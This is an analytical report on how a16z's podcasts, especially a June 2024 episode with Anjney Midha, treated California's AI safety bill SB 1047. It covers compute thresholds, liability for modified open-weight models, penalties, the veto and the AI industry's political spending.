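# AI regulation on Derrick Harris's AI + a16z podcast, including California's SB 1047

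## Derrick Harris, the podcast and the firm behind it

AI + a16z is a podcast about artificial intelligence from Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm usually known as a16z. The firm invests in AI companies and campaigns on how governments should regulate them. Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm, hosted or co-hosted many of the show's episodes in 2024. Most are about building and selling AI products, but a handful discuss regulation. One episode of the firm's older show, the a16z Podcast, is about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.

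### Harris and his part in the show

Harris was a journalist before he moved into venture capital. According to his a16z biography, he has a degree in print journalism and a law degree from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and began his career at Gigaom, a technology news site, where he covered cloud computing, data and AI. Fortune published articles by him in September 2015, including one on Ford's use of data from connected cars. He then went to work for the companies he had been writing about, including Mesosphere, which made software for running data centres, and later part of VMware, where he managed editorial work. Software Engineering Daily's *Mesosphere and Tech Journalism with Derrick Harris* dates from his time at Mesosphere. On an earlier podcast of his own, *The Architecht Show*, he interviewed people in cloud computing, AI and data science, and he was still releasing episodes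 in December 2020.

At a16z he covered business technology and AI for Future, the firm's online magazine, and then managed content for its computing infrastructure and American Dynamism investment teams. The latter covers defence and other industries the firm considers important to the country. His title was "editorial partner" in April 2024 and "venture editor" in June. Nothing in these editorial jobs suggests that he chose the firm's investments or set its policy, and most of the opinions on the show belong to the people he interviewed.

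In 2024, Harris and one of the firm's investors usually interviewed a founder together. Sometimes Harris interviewed one alone, as with Nikhil Buduma of the health care company Ambience in September 2024. In other episodes, an investor led the conversation and the notes don't mention Harris.

It is unclear whether Harris still worked on the show in 2026. The directory PlayPodcasts listed him as the publisher of a16z's feed in mid-May of that year, but a publisher's name can stay unchanged in a feed's settings for years after someone else takes over the work. The episode notes from January to April 2026 credit other hosts, such as the investors Martin Casado, Matt Bornstein and Yoko Li, and never mention him. The notes for 7 February 2025 still listed him among the people to follow.

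### What the podcast covers

a16z (2024) released a two-minute trailer on 8 April 2024 and the first two episodes on 12 April, promising discussions of models, cybersecurity and the tools for building with generative AI. By mid-May 2026 there were 96 episodes, about 70 hours in all, and a later listing of a16z's feed has 101.

The show has kept to that plan. Its guests talk about databases for language models, image generators, customer-support bots, the supply of graphics chips and, often, security. Regulation sometimes comes up in passing. According to the notes for a November 2025 episode with Beyang Liu of the coding company Sourcegraph, American companies have retreated from open models because of "regulatory fear". In January 2026 Casado argued that rules on power and data centres were holding AI back more than technical limits were. Only a few conversations deal with AI law at length,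 and the table lists the five most relevant to this report.

| Date | Episode | Feed | Speakers | Harris's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2024 | Making the Most of Open Source in AI (a panel from February) | AI + a16z | Jim Zemlin (Linux Foundation), Mitchell Baker (Mozilla), Percy Liang (Stanford), Anjney Midha (a16z) | Listed as a participant |
| 24 May 2024 | Open Models, a replay from December 2023 | AI + a16z, first on the a16z Podcast | Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Midha | Not named |
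| 6 June 2024 | California's Senate Bill 1047: What You Need to Know | a16z Podcast | Midha, Harris | Questioned Midha |
| 2 August 2024 | Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams | AI + a16z | Ian Webster (Promptfoo), Midha | Not named |
| 20 January 2026 | How Should AI Be Regulated? Use vs. Development | AI + a16z | Casado, Jai Ramaswamy, Matt Perault (all a16z) | Not named |

Harris therefore took part in two of the five, and the one on SB 1047, which he hosted, did not run on AI + a16z. a16z's *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024) is episode 792 of the a16z Podcast, which the firm has since renamed The a16z Show. The episode numbering on AI + a16z leaves no gap for a second copy. a16z (2024) numbered the 24 May episode as the tenth and the 21 June episode as the thirteenth, and the two in between, on 7 and 14 June, are interviews about image models and about running AI agents. The only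 mention of the bill is in the notes to the Webster episode, where a16z links to the SB 1047 conversation as further reading.

The firm introduced AI + a16z as a podcast that "captures our thinking on AI", but the legal notice on its website attributes the views in its podcasts to the individuals who express them and disclaims them on behalf of the firm's investment adviser. The January 2026 conversation is a better guide to the firm's own position than Midha's opinion of a bill, since its notes present it as explaining a principle in a16z's published roadmap for federal legislation.

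### SB 1047 and two terms it depends on

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He wanted the developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. Midha (2024), an opponent of the bill, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the edited transcript of the podcast conversation, that it would apply above certain thresholds of computing power and cost, make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and require a certification before training began. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Midha and Harris (2024), in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, told listeners that an Assembly vote in August "would cement it into law", omitting the governor's role, which the transcript included two weeks later.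 The Assembly passed the bill in late August. Sriram, in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast recorded minutes afterwards, reported that it had passed with the minimum number of votes and credited Casado with leading the campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No agency or court ever applied SB 1047, so every claim about its effects is a prediction based on its text.

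A good part of the argument turns on training compute. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total number of single arithmetic steps, or floating point operations (FLOP), is the training compute. For language models, engineers commonly estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

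where tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the 10^26 that SB 1047 set as its main line. The attraction for a lawmaker is that a developer can work this figure out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

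The other term is open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Speakers on the podcast mostly call such models "open source". A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do either once people have copies, and cannot stop them from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Liability for later misuse is therefore a greater risk for open-weight developers. It also affects companies well below any compute threshold, because many startups build on open models that somebody else paid to train. If developers stopped releasing these models, those startups would lose their cheapest starting point, which is why a bill about the largest models concerns an investor in small companies.

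### The firm's investments

a16z has often funded the founders who appear on AI + a16z. The notes to early episodes with the heads of Pinecone, Socket and Ideogram link to the firm's announcements of its investments in those companies. Other episodes carry only a standing notice that a16z "may maintain investments in the companies discussed", so listeners have to find out for themselves which companies it has invested in.

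The guests who spoke about regulation fit the pattern. Mensch's company, Mistral, is a French developer that became known for open-weight models. In *Matt Bornstein*, a post announcing a colleague's promotion, Casado (2026) lists Mistral among the companies Bornstein had worked on. a16z led Mistral's large funding round in December 2023, the month of the Mensch interview. The firm also led the 2024 seed rounds of Promptfoo and of Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models whose founders discussed openness on the show that August.

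Both founders' policy positions suit their businesses, but for different reasons. Rules on model developers would apply directly to Mistral. Promptfoo sells tools that attack AI applications to find their weaknesses, so regulating applications, as Webster prefers, would, if anything, bring his company customers.

### The firm's political spending

By 2025 the firm was also spending on elections. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network aimed to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it regarded as holding the industry back. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) placed the donations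 in the context of Silicon Valley's effort to fend off state rules on AI, of which SB 1047 had been an example.

The firm's founders supplied most of the money raised by Leading the Future, the network's central committee. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by 31 March 2026, together about two thirds of the committee's $75.5 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total for the whole network, including affiliates, above $140 million. The Latin Times, citing The New York Times, put federal contributions from a16z and its founders for AI and cryptocurrency combined at more than $115 million, ahead of George Soros and Elon Musk.

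Supporters of stricter rules had money too. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit with three allied super PACs, had received $20 million from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic stipulated that its money should not go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that the two sides spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for and against the Democrat Alex Bores in a single New York contest.

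The spending brought poor returns in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI committees had spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. They won every race in which their candidate was already safe, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending was in contested general elections. Because these groups had largely stayed out of close races, the results shouldn't be read as a verdict on AI regulation.

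### What the money implies

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Andreessen and Horowitz among a small group of donors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, who together gave over $180 million to organizations tied to the industry. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, argues that such sums drown out everyone else. John O'Farrell, who left a16z in 2025 after nearly 15 years there, faulted the firm and other investors for opposing AI regulation in an op-ed that Capoot covered in *Former Andreessen Horowitz partner criticizes VC firm's anti-AI regulation efforts*.

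The firm's interests help to explain who spoke on the podcasts, but they don't refute anything said there. In the discussions of SB 1047 and again in January 2026, every speaker worked for a16z, and none had a reason to make the strongest case for the other side. An investor in open-weight models may still be right that training compute is a bad measure of danger, which can be tested by looking at what models of different sizes can do. The donations to Leading the Future did not shape the 2024 episodes, which came out more than a year before the group existed.

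How much a listener should discount for this depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check what Midha said about the wording of SB 1047 against the text, so his employer hardly matters there. But his forecasts of what the bill would have done to startups and open models will never be tested because of the veto, and they depend a good deal on the judgment of people with money at stake.

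## The SB 1047 conversation: which models the bill would cover

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, objected first to SB 1047's scope. Most of the bill's duties fell on developers of a "covered model". He expected that category to grow from a handful of models at the largest companies to include startups' models too. Whether he was right depends on the version of the bill, because Senator Wiener rewrote the definition between the Senate vote in May 2024 and the publication of Midha's interview on 19 June.

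### Midha's objections

Midha compared training compute to the steel that goes into a car. The amount of steel may distinguish a sedan from a truck, but it is a poor guide to what either can do. He thought any fixed number would go out of date as algorithms improved and computing got cheaper. Developers would soon match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far fewer. He concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the technology giants.

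By then Wiener had added a second condition, that the computing power must also cost more than $100 million. Midha saw the same flaw in it, and also complained that nobody had defined the cost. He asked whether it included buying data, paying researchers, earlier training runs, or human feedback on the model's answers, and whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model (trained it further on new data) would have to add the original model's cost. He said small teams couldn't afford to work this out, while large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the definitions to suit themselves. He called the result "blatant regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it should restrain.

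### How the definition changed

Midha's conclusion that better algorithms would bring more models under the law holds only if the law also covers models based on their capabilities. A threshold that only counts operations, set at 10^26, would not cover a model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it matched one trained with 10^26.

The original February text of SB 1047, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The version the Senate passed kept a performance test, covering a model if its developer used enough compute to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording appears as deleted text in the June version, California Legislature's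 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The date in that clause mattered most because it set the standard at the level of 2024. The compute needed to reach that level would fall every year, so the law would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Midha was therefore right about the text the Senate passed. Labenz read the May version the same way, although he favoured the bill, in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast episode from August.

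The amended bill, published on 5 June, the day before a16z released the podcast, dropped the performance clause and added the cost condition. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a MultiState newsletter on state legislation, attributed the change to critics' fears that the clause would eventually cover smaller models. Midha discusses the new cost condition in the published interview, but his prediction fits only the old text.

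| Version (2024) | Model trained from scratch | Fine-tuned model | Similar performance with less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | More than 10^26 operations | No separate line | Covered |
| Passed by the Senate, 21 May | More than 10^26 operations | No separate line | Covered, by the standard of 2024 |
| Amended, 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Not a mere derivative if fine-tuning took over 25% of the original compute | Not covered |
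| Committee amendments, 18 June | As on 5 June; a state body could reset the compute figure from 2027 | A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Not covered |
| Final bill, August | As on 18 June | As on 18 June, and more than $10 million | Not covered |

The committee amendments partly met the complaint about fixed numbers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a new state division would update the compute figure every year from 2027 to keep up with the technology, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. In the text that the California Legislature passed in August, the Government Operations Agency would update the compute figure instead, and a Board of Frontier Models would approve its regulations. If the agency didn't update it, the figure would stay at 10^26. The dollar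 amounts would rise with consumer prices.

### The Macintosh G4

In one exchange, the questioner, labelled only "a16z" in the published text, mistook the bill's computing threshold for a measure of speed, an error unrelated to the differences between versions of the bill. The questioner described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second" and remarked that the Macintosh G4, a desktop computer of the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. Midha replied, "That's a great historical example," although he had just correctly explained that FLOPs in this context are the total used to train a model.

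The G4 example mistakes the bill's threshold of 10^26 total operations for a limit on speed. A G4 performed very roughly 10^9 operations a second, so it would have to run for 10^17 seconds, or about 3.2 billion years, to reach that total. The bill's one speed threshold applied to operators of computing clusters, who had to check on customers buying enough compute to train a covered model. It was 10^20 operations a second, about 100 billion times the speed of a G4.

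The story presumably comes from the export controls of the period, which did restrict computers by speed. a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener in August, used those controls more carefully. It pointed out that rules written to stop the sale of supercomputers to certain countries would apply to today's smartphones, and gave the iPhone 14's speed as 15.8 trillion operations a second. That is a fair warning about how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. But the same phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. An ordinary buyer can exceed a limit on speed by purchasing a newer machine, while reaching 10^26 operations requires deciding to run thousands of chips for months and paying for them.

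### What the cost condition does

How much they would pay can be worked out from two round assumptions. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which comes to about $139 million. A model just over the compute line therefore meets both conditions. If the price of a chip-hour halves, the same run costs $69 million and the model drops out of the bill. At $1 an hour, a developer would have to use more than 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, and at 50 cents about 2.9 × 10^26. Cheaper chips raise the amount of compute at which the duties begin.

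Under a compute threshold alone, each fall in price would let more developers afford 10^26 operations and so bring more of them under the bill, as Midha feared. The cost condition prevents this, so it is hard to agree with him that the condition had "the same fundamental flaws" as the original threshold.

Better algorithms would take models out of the bill's coverage even if chip prices stayed the same. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who helped shape the bill, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez of The 80,000 Hours Podcast in August 2024. He recalled an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency improves by "a single-digit multiple" each year. If the multiple is three, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25, for roughly $15 million. The Senate's text would have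 given that developer the same duties as the company that spent $139 million. The final bill would have given it none, so by August the definition was more likely to cover too few models than too many.

The 5 June text had already settled some of Midha's questions about what counts as cost. It counted only computing power, at average cloud prices as reasonably assessed by the developer, which leaves out salaries and data purchases. The final bill then counted the cost of fine-tuning separately, so a fine-tuner would not have to add the cost of the original model. Midha had a better point about earlier training runs, since neither definition makes clear whether failed or experimental runs count towards the total.

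Other opponents had raised the same difficulty, including the International Center for Law & Economics. Its *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) warned that the regulator would have a reason to dig through companies' finances to find covered models. It also objected that a company would be regulated permanently for a model over the line, even though compute prices fall quickly and a competitor might train one only six months later. This objection is sound, since the developer who paid $139 million keeps its duties while a rival who pays $69 million for an identical run has none. That is unfair to the first developer, but it will usually be the larger company, so the unfairness tends to help startups.

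### Startups and regulatory capture

In his main reply about startups, Calvin told Rodriguez that criticism like Midha's had helped bring about the cost condition, and that anyone who can spend $100 million on training a model can afford to test it for safety. He estimated that complying would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or between about $1.4 million and $12.5 million for the $139 million run. Calvin was not neutral, since his organisation co-sponsored the bill, and he based his estimate on conversations with people familiar with such work. But even $12.5 million is small compared with the cost of the chips.

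Wiener had made the same point directly to both investors in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), telling them that the bill did not cover startups at all. a16z answered that even early-stage AI startups "have training costs that routinely exceed" $100 million. It cited several startups, including some it had invested in, that had raised well over that sum to pay for training. But the condition counted only money spent on compute for a single model, not money raised.

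The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the number covered would probably triple within a year. This misreads the definition, because that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4) had been trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. The letter was also wrong that "anyone" who modified a covered model would come under the law. The duties fell on developers, and the committee's draft had already limited that term to those who trained or fine-tuned above the set amounts. a16z was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition at the time, and the final bill added one of $10 million.

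The letter's larger argument, that more models would cross 10^26 as companies scaled up, was sound. It cited growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year, and Calvin himself expected the first covered models in 2025. A venture capitalist might well have called some of their developers startups. Calvin admitted that people in the Bay Area will call a $20 billion company a startup. The two sides were partly disagreeing about what counts as a startup, and a16z's claim is much more plausible for a heavily funded model developer than for the small teams and academics Midha described.

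The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. If large companies had wanted the bill as a barrier against rivals, they would probably have supported it, but most didn't. Transformer's *Wiener* quoted the senator saying that big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", and noted that the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM backed, opposed it. OpenAI later opposed it too. Anthropic came closest to support, judging in the end that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

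Midha's narrower claim, that well-staffed companies would bend the definitions afterwards, could be true even if none of them had wanted the bill. The bill would have let a state agency revise the compute figure every year, which would have made the agency an obvious target for lobbying. According to Calvin, Anthropic had already won a good fraction of the changes it asked for while the bill was in the legislature. But those changes mostly loosened the bill for every covered developer, and the agency could not have extended it to newly trained models that cost less than $100 million to train. The capture Midha predicted was possible, but the bill left less room for it to hurt small companies than he suggested.

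### Newsom's reason for the veto

Governor Newsom also objected to the definition, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but did not write that the bill would cover startups.

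Calvin had conceded much of this to Rodriguez a month earlier. He said the bill would miss some dangerous models and would not do much if algorithms improved dramatically. He compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but lets drivers know what is allowed. He also doubted that any state law could contain a dangerous model that somebody could train for $10,000, and preferred to set the threshold where a law might change what developers do. The 10^26 threshold was a step beyond models such as GPT-4, which he said had not turned out to be incredibly dangerous.

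Newsom's argument supports a broader bill better than it supports having no bill. A law that misses small models can still reduce the danger from large ones, unless the false sense of security it creates does more harm than its precautions prevent, and he offered no evidence of that. The clause that Wiener deleted in June would have addressed part of the objection by covering models that performed as well with less compute, though perhaps not specialized models that do poorly on general benchmarks. Restoring it would have brought back the problem Midha complained about. Despite his doubts about regulating models by size, Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a lighter law that kept the 10^26 threshold.

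## The SB 1047 conversation: liability, open models and catastrophic risk

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. For as long as people used the model, the developer would have had to conduct yearly reviews, sign a statement of compliance and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

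Midha thought this would be ruinous because developers would have to prove that their models could never do certain kinds of harm, would be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies, and would risk prison. He expected developers to move away as a result, and open-source AI research in the United States to be "completely crushed". He proposed "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at malicious users instead.

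The bill changed a good deal that summer. The table compares its text when the podcast came out with the version legislators passed in August.

| Rule | 5 June 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" about dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Fine-tuned copies | Original developer answers until fine-tuning exceeds 25% of the original compute | Original developer answers until fine-tuning reaches 3 × 10^25 operations and costs over $10 million |
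| Lying in a compliance filing | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the model's compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new nine-member board |

### Proving a negative

According to Midha, a developer would have to prove that a model "can't possibly be used" for any of the bill's hazardous capabilities, which is impossible. The bill never required that much. Until June, a developer who wanted an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability. The 5 June text replaced this with reasonable assurance, and specified that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The exemption was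 also optional, so a developer who couldn't give the assurance could still train and release the model if its safeguards prevented an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 did have a problem close to the one Midha described. Developers had to decide whether they qualified for the exemption before training, when they had no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce overstated the problem when it called this a catch-22 that would prevent developers from training frontier models at all, since they could skip the exemption, train under the full set of precautions and test afterwards. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the rule was confusing, and its amendments removed the exemption the day before a16z published Midha's interview.

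Midha also called the definitions of harm too vague, and he was partly right. The June text listed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. It also included "other grave threats" of comparable severity. The bill never specified a number for "mass casualties", and the open-ended last item stayed in to the end. The California Legislature's final text narrowed the rest. It counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

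The August change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care addressed another complaint from a16z, which had pointed out that the bill explained what reasonable assurance was not but never defined it. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done. The final text required courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That is still a loose standard for an industry with few settled practices. Calvin, who had helped to shape the bill, admitted to Labenz that it was vague and called this both a bug and a feature.

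### Modified models and the car-maker analogy

Midha's second objection was stronger. The bill required the original developer to guard against what others might do with altered copies of its model, even heavily altered ones. But he exaggerated when he said that developers would be responsible for "any misuse" of a modified model, because the bill required reasonable safeguards and did not make developers pay for every harm.

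The Assembly committee showed how large it was with some rough figures. According to a leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. If each token takes a similar amount of compute in both cases, the share of the original compute needed to start changing the model is

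200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-8,

or about one part in 65 million. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for changes up to 25 percent of the original compute, some 16 million times as much. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety over such a range. It nevertheless kept a similar threshold.

The August amendments did little about this. Labenz thought the new $10 million condition for fine-tuners was too high and possibly unfair to Meta. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the required 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so in practice a fine-tuner would have had to spend about four times the $10 million.

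The final text also seems to contain a drafting error. It counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that somebody has stripped of its safeguards for a few hundred dollars, the case that most worried the bill's supporters. Rodriguez took the bill to mean that the original developer remained responsible when the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. A court might well have agreed, because developers had a separate duty to assess the risks of later modifications.

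Midha compared this to holding car manufacturers liable for every accident caused by a driver who has modified the car. The comparison overstates the liability, since a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law. When Rodriguez asked Calvin about a similar analogy with engine makers, he said they can be liable even when their engines are misused, if some explode and the makers could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

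Calvin's reply works better for models that stay on a company's servers than for open-weight ones. An engine maker can usually choose another design, but an open-weight developer in 2024 had no such option because, as Labenz noted, research on tamper-resistant safeguards was still at an early stage. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, the only reasonable precaution might have been to withhold the weights. That may be the right outcome, as Calvin thought, but it is a tighter restriction than any that car makers face in ordinary design.

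### Prison and penalties

The introduction to Midha's interview correctly says that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the state could go to jail for perjury. Midha then exaggerated this, saying that founders and academics risked "jail time" if other people misused their models. No version of the bill made that a crime. In the June text, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, and a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could correct the error within 30 days of finishing training.

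Wiener called the prison claim a scare tactic, because perjury requires an intentional lie and a wrong prediction about a model isn't one. a16z replied that officers would have to swear to things nobody can know precisely, such as how much harm a model might cause. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This is a sensible criticism of the perjury clause, but it doesn't support what Midha said. The August amendments removed the clause. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, confirmed that no criminal violations remained.

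Financial ruin was a more realistic fear than prison, but the civil penalties were capped. For a model that cost $139 million in compute, the maximum penalty was $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. A developer could also owe damages, including punitive damages, which had no fixed limit.

SB 1047 did not require a catastrophe before the attorney general could sue. Wiener made the bill sound narrower by writing that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text allowed an injunction if there was bodily harm, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text moved that condition from injunctions to civil penalties, so a court could have ordered a developer to fix a dangerous model before it hurt anyone.

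The state body lost much of its independence in August. The interview's introduction described the Frontier Model Division as funded by "fees and fines", but the June text gave it only fees. The division was meant to review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general. Anthropic asked Wiener to abolish it. In the Lawfare podcast *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), Wiener said he was "not wedded" to it. The final bill gave some of the division's work to the Government Operations Agency.

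### Did developers already face this liability?

Calvin and Wiener both argued that the bill added little to existing law. Calvin told Rodriguez that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care, with no exception for harm done by a computer. He thought technology companies had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The disclaimer in an open-source licence would not protect a developer either, because it binds only the people who accept the licence and not a stranger whom the model injures. Wiener went further and called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than existing liability, because anyone harmed can bring an ordinary negligence claim, while only the attorney general could enforce SB 1047.

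If they were right, "zero liability at the model layer" would defeat SB 1047 and, taken literally, also give developers an immunity they don't have now.

a16z answered that a contract usually governs the use of software and bars negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is true of a customer whose program loses money. It matters much less for the bill's harms, which include mass deaths and wrecked infrastructure, and whose victims would mostly have signed no contract with the developer.

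But Wiener's comparison was also misleading. The bill made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so developers would have faced new liability on top of their existing liability. They would also have had to pay for audits and write a protocol before anything had gone wrong.

The best criticism from outside the industry came from Dean W. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Ball told Labenz that the August bill was much better than the original, but he doubted that existing law covered software in practice, because people who try to sue over a costly bug usually struggle. He then asked how a court would decide that a model had "materially enabled" a cyberattack, since investigators might learn which model the attacker used without recovering the prompts. An ambitious prosecutor could bring a case on that limited evidence, and a single judge's opinion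 would set the standard for the whole country.

More broadly, Ball argued that regulating models was a radical step, even if the first law was mild. He wanted more evidence that AI was about to become far more capable before giving up the freedom to publish software without permission. He acknowledged that if lawmakers wait, they may act in a panic after a disaster. Calvin thought liability suited this uncertainty because a developer whose model causes no harm would owe nothing. Rodriguez objected that the bill had costs even if the risks proved imaginary, and Calvin fell back on arguing that those costs were small.

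Ball was more convincing than Calvin on how unpredictable the first case would be. But that unpredictability is less convincing as an argument against having a statute, because a judge in a negligence suit would lack the same evidence and would also have no definition of the harm to start from.

### Leaving California, and the effect on open models

Midha predicted that "most startups" would relocate, although most would not have had a covered model. Wiener and Calvin replied that companies with one would gain nothing by moving, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. a16z pointed out that the bill doesn't contain that rule, and it appears in neither the June text nor the final one. The firm argued that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by leaving California.

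Calvin's best precedent was California's ban on selling pork from animals kept in very small cages, which applies wherever the farm is and which the US Supreme Court upheld in 2023. By the same logic, a developer who moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians would probably have gained little. Companies can still withhold a product, as Apple and Meta had recently done with some AI features in the European Union. Calvin accepted that enough regulation could drive a company out of a market, but he thought SB 1047 was nowhere near that point.

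The bill would not have crushed open-source research. It covered no existing model, and Calvin expected that the best open model costing under $100 million would keep improving every year. Wiener insisted that the shutdown duty had never applied to copies outside a developer's control. When a16z objected in early August that the wording still covered those copies, the legislature settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer".

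Midha had a point when it came to the very largest open models. Calvin gave Rodriguez the example of a future "Llama 7" that Meta finds can easily attack critical infrastructure. Meta adds a safeguard and publishes the weights, then somebody removes the safeguard for a small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin didn't think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable. Ball worried that open-weight developers could never pass an audit if the state's rules required auditors to examine how customers used a model, because the developers don't have that data.

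### Midha on catastrophic risk

Midha dismissed the catastrophic risks behind the bill as "entirely non-existent concerns". He considered AI models neutral tools, no different from databases. He granted that they may let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but said the basic kinds of attack, such as spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), deepfakes and misinformation, stay the same. He wanted governments to put AI "security", meaning defence against human attackers, ahead of AI "safety", which he considered largely science fiction.

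None of those three examples is on SB 1047's list of harms. But speed and scale are much of the difference between an ordinary cyberattack and one that does $500 million of damage, so he conceded more than he seemed to realise. The comparison with databases doesn't help him much either. A database returns what somebody has put into it, and if models did no more than that with public information, the final bill would have excluded the resulting harm.

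If a future model, like the one in Calvin's Llama 7 example, could find flaws in critical software that no expert had noticed, it would be producing new knowledge, which no database does.

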